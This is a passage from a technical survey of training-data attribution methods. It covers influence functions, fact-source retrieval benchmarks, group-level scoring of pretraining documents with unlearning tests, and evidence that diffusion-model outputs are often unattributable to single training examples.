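In a small invented case, $\sigma^2$ and every $v_x$ start at 1. Two identical examples each have a covariance of 0.8 with the query, and a third example, unrelated to them, has 0.5. Their values are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.125, so a simple ranking would pick both copies first. After the first copy is picked, the second one's covariance falls to 0.4 and its variance to 0.5. Its value is then $0.16/1.5 = 0.107$, so the third example comes next. These values have no sign, so they can't separate helpful examples from harmful ones.

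Tailor and colleagues test their sets of training examples directly. They remove the top-ranked set and check whether the prediction changes, look for planted examples known to have caused a behaviour, and retrain on only the chosen examples to see how much accuracy remains.

A less exact method may work just as well for removing data. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) looked for the training data behind unintended behaviours such as writing insecure code. Simple first-order scores matched or beat standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times as fast, but they got worse when the data distribution shifted substantially. The direct test should therefore use data like those the method will be used on in practice.

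Finding mislabelled examples involves ranking examples by their influence on themselves, so a correlation measured over other queries has little bearing on it. Some scores that suit other uses work badly here. Tailor and colleagues discuss RelatIF, a version of the influence function that divides by an example's influence on itself. It helps explain a single output because it picks fewer of the examples that influence everything, but those examples are often outliers or mislabelled, so it is less useful for finding wrong labels. Testing a score on deliberately planted wrong labels requires several models, because Nguyen and colleagues found that the results varied widely among theirs.

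To predict the size of a change, the user should test the approximation on removals as large as those they have in mind, because a line fitted to single removals can fail for larger groups. Its error on new removals should also be smaller than the error from always predicting the average effect.

### Finding the source of a fact

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, argue that better agreement with retraining doesn't guarantee better retrieval of sources. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. In one task, each invented function returns a fixed invented token. In the other, invented rules send objects to one of two queues.

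The experiments varied the number of documents per fact, $N$, and measured Recall@N, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that ranked in the top $N$. The function task also had a version with distractors, which are one-line statements about a different function, written in the same format as the query.

With 50 functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 when each fact had one document to below 0.1 when each had 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient methods stayed below 0.35. Distractors lowered TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, did well in every setting. But the invented function names make word matching unusually easy, and Yu and colleagues call for datasets without this shortcut.

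They trace much of the failure to the loss. A language model's usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Its gradient is related to that of another loss, the negative log-odds, by

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

Once the model has learned a fact, it assigns a high probability to the token that states it. Cross-entropy multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01 when $p = 0.99$, but multiplies a filler word's gradient by 0.5 when $p = 0.5$. The filler words then dominate the document's score.

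Yu and colleagues changed the loss used to compute the gradients to the negative log-odds, and they averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. Before these changes, Grad-Dot's recall with 50 documents per fact and distractors was 0.01, no better than chance for finding 50 documents among 5,000. The new loss alone raised recall to 0.35, the token selection alone to 0.30, and both together to 1.00.

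The improvement also appeared in retraining tests on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark for tracing facts. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds and measured the drop in the model's accuracy on the facts. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Both changes together increased it from 7% to 23% for Grad-Dot and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

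They argue against relying on agreement because leave-one-out retraining is noisy, citing Nguyen and colleagues. This is a weak reason, because noise lowers agreement but doesn't make high agreement misleading. Their own benchmark suggests a better reason, which is that removing one example has little effect when others, such as duplicates, teach the same thing. If 50 documents teach the same fact, a method that estimated every leave-one-out effect perfectly would score all 50 near zero and could rank them no higher than unrelated documents.

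An influence function requires the gradient of the training loss, so using the negative log-odds instead could lower its correlation with leave-one-out effects while helping it find more sources. Recall is therefore a better basis than correlation for choosing a method to find sources.

An approximation that reliably finds the sources of factual answers may be less useful for other questions. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), the answers to factual questions often appeared in the top 0.01% of pretraining documents ranked by influence, but the answers to reasoning questions did not. Single documents also had much less influence on the model's reasoning than on its factual answers, so there may be no source document to retrieve for a reasoning question.

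### Scoring groups of documents

When scores for single documents are too noisy, their averages over large groups may still be informative. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues used this approach in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) to study which kinds of text support social reasoning in OLMo3-7B, a language model with public training data. They scored 5.68 million pretraining documents and averaged the scores within each of 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They cite earlier work by Basu and colleagues and by Grosse and colleagues for the claim that single-document scores are too unreliable.

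Averaging can remove much of the noise. Suppose differences between bins make up only 1% of the variance in document scores and the rest is independent noise. Most bins contain about 10,000 documents, so averaging divides the noise variance by about 10,000, leaving noise as only about 1% of the variance between bin averages. But averaging can't remove errors that all the documents in a bin share, such as those from a format whose gradients are always long. All the scores also come from one pretraining run, so the seed may shift whole bins together.

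Across the bins, scores on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, had Pearson correlations of 0.06 to 0.22 with scores on three tests of science reasoning and of scientific and social knowledge, while those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. One bin contributes a good deal to this contrast, though Matlin and colleagues write that no single bin drives it. The bin for customer-support text about literature is 16 standard deviations above the mean for SocialIQA and below the mean for the other three tests. Pearson correlation depends on squared distances from the mean, and this bin alone accounts for 44% of their total for SocialIQA. Without it, the three SocialIQA correlations would be about 0.35 to 0.37, still far below 0.76.

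These correlations compare attribution scores only with each other, so Matlin and colleagues also ran a causal test. They used unlearning, which is further training that makes a finished model worse on chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they compared unlearning the highest-scoring documents with unlearning random ones from the same topic. The table gives the additional accuracy loss they report from unlearning the highest-scoring documents, for 24 topics and three seeds.

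| Benchmark | Median difference, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | -0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | -0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | -0.26 | -0.43 to -0.09 |

The scores clearly picked out important documents for only one of the four benchmarks. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning high-scoring ones. Because the random documents came from the same topic, the test checks the ranking within topics and leaves the map of the 576 bins largely untested. Testing the map would require unlearning equal numbers of documents from high-scoring and low-scoring bins. On two other open models, targeted unlearning again had a selective effect, but the map was different, so a map from one model and its training data shouldn't guide decisions about another.

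### When no single example matters

Explaining one output assumes that some training examples affected it. Zheng Dai and David Gifford tested this assumption for image generators in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. MIT's announcement, *When AI art has no author* (WebWire, 2026), describes how they avoided retraining. They built each generator from many smaller components and trained each component on a different part of the data. To remove an image, they switched off every component trained on it. The remaining components were trained without the image, so the result was exact and involved no new seed.

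Researchers tested 24 image generators, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. For each generated image, they removed different pieces of the training data one at a time and recorded the largest change in the output. This change shrank as an inverse power of training set size. Often, removing any one image, or every image by one artist, left the output unchanged. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows an example output from a model trained on the work of 744 artists, next to the versions with each artist left out.

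This generator is unusual because of its components, so ordinary diffusion models could behave differently. Dai and Gifford checked this on a small scale by training 1,282 separate models and found the same effect. It also persisted when they removed the same fraction of the data at every dataset size, so it can't be explained by each removal being a smaller share of a larger dataset. It is still unknown whether large language models behave the same way.

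Leave-one-out retraining needs many more seeds as the training set grows. If effects shrink in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$ and the seed noise stays the same, the noise-to-signal ratio and the number of seeds needed to reach a given cap both grow in proportion to $n^{2\beta}$. In a model that predicts a mean, $\beta$ is 1, so ten times the data would take a hundred times as many seeds for each removal.

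A piece of training data can influence an output even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. Dai argues that it makes little sense to attribute an output to such a piece, which is sound only as a statement about leave-one-out effects. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, any one of the 50 documents that teach a fact may be dispensable, but the model couldn't know the fact if all 50 were removed. Similarly, a generated portrait can depend on thousands of similar portraits without depending on any one of them.

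Leave-one-out retraining is a reasonable standard when single examples have measurable effects, as in small training sets or when a query nearly copies a training example. Otherwise, the test should remove groups large enough to have a measurable effect, such as all the images in one style. *GUDA* (2026) estimates the effects of such groups in diffusion models with brief additional training instead of retraining from scratch. Its estimates also need to be checked against retraining, which may be feasible for some groups when there are a few dozen of them instead of millions of images.

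A ranking always puts some training example first, even when no single example had a noticeable effect. Anyone who uses attribution to explain an output should also report how much the output changes when the model is retrained without the top-ranked examples, because the ranking hasn't explained the output if removing them changes nothing.
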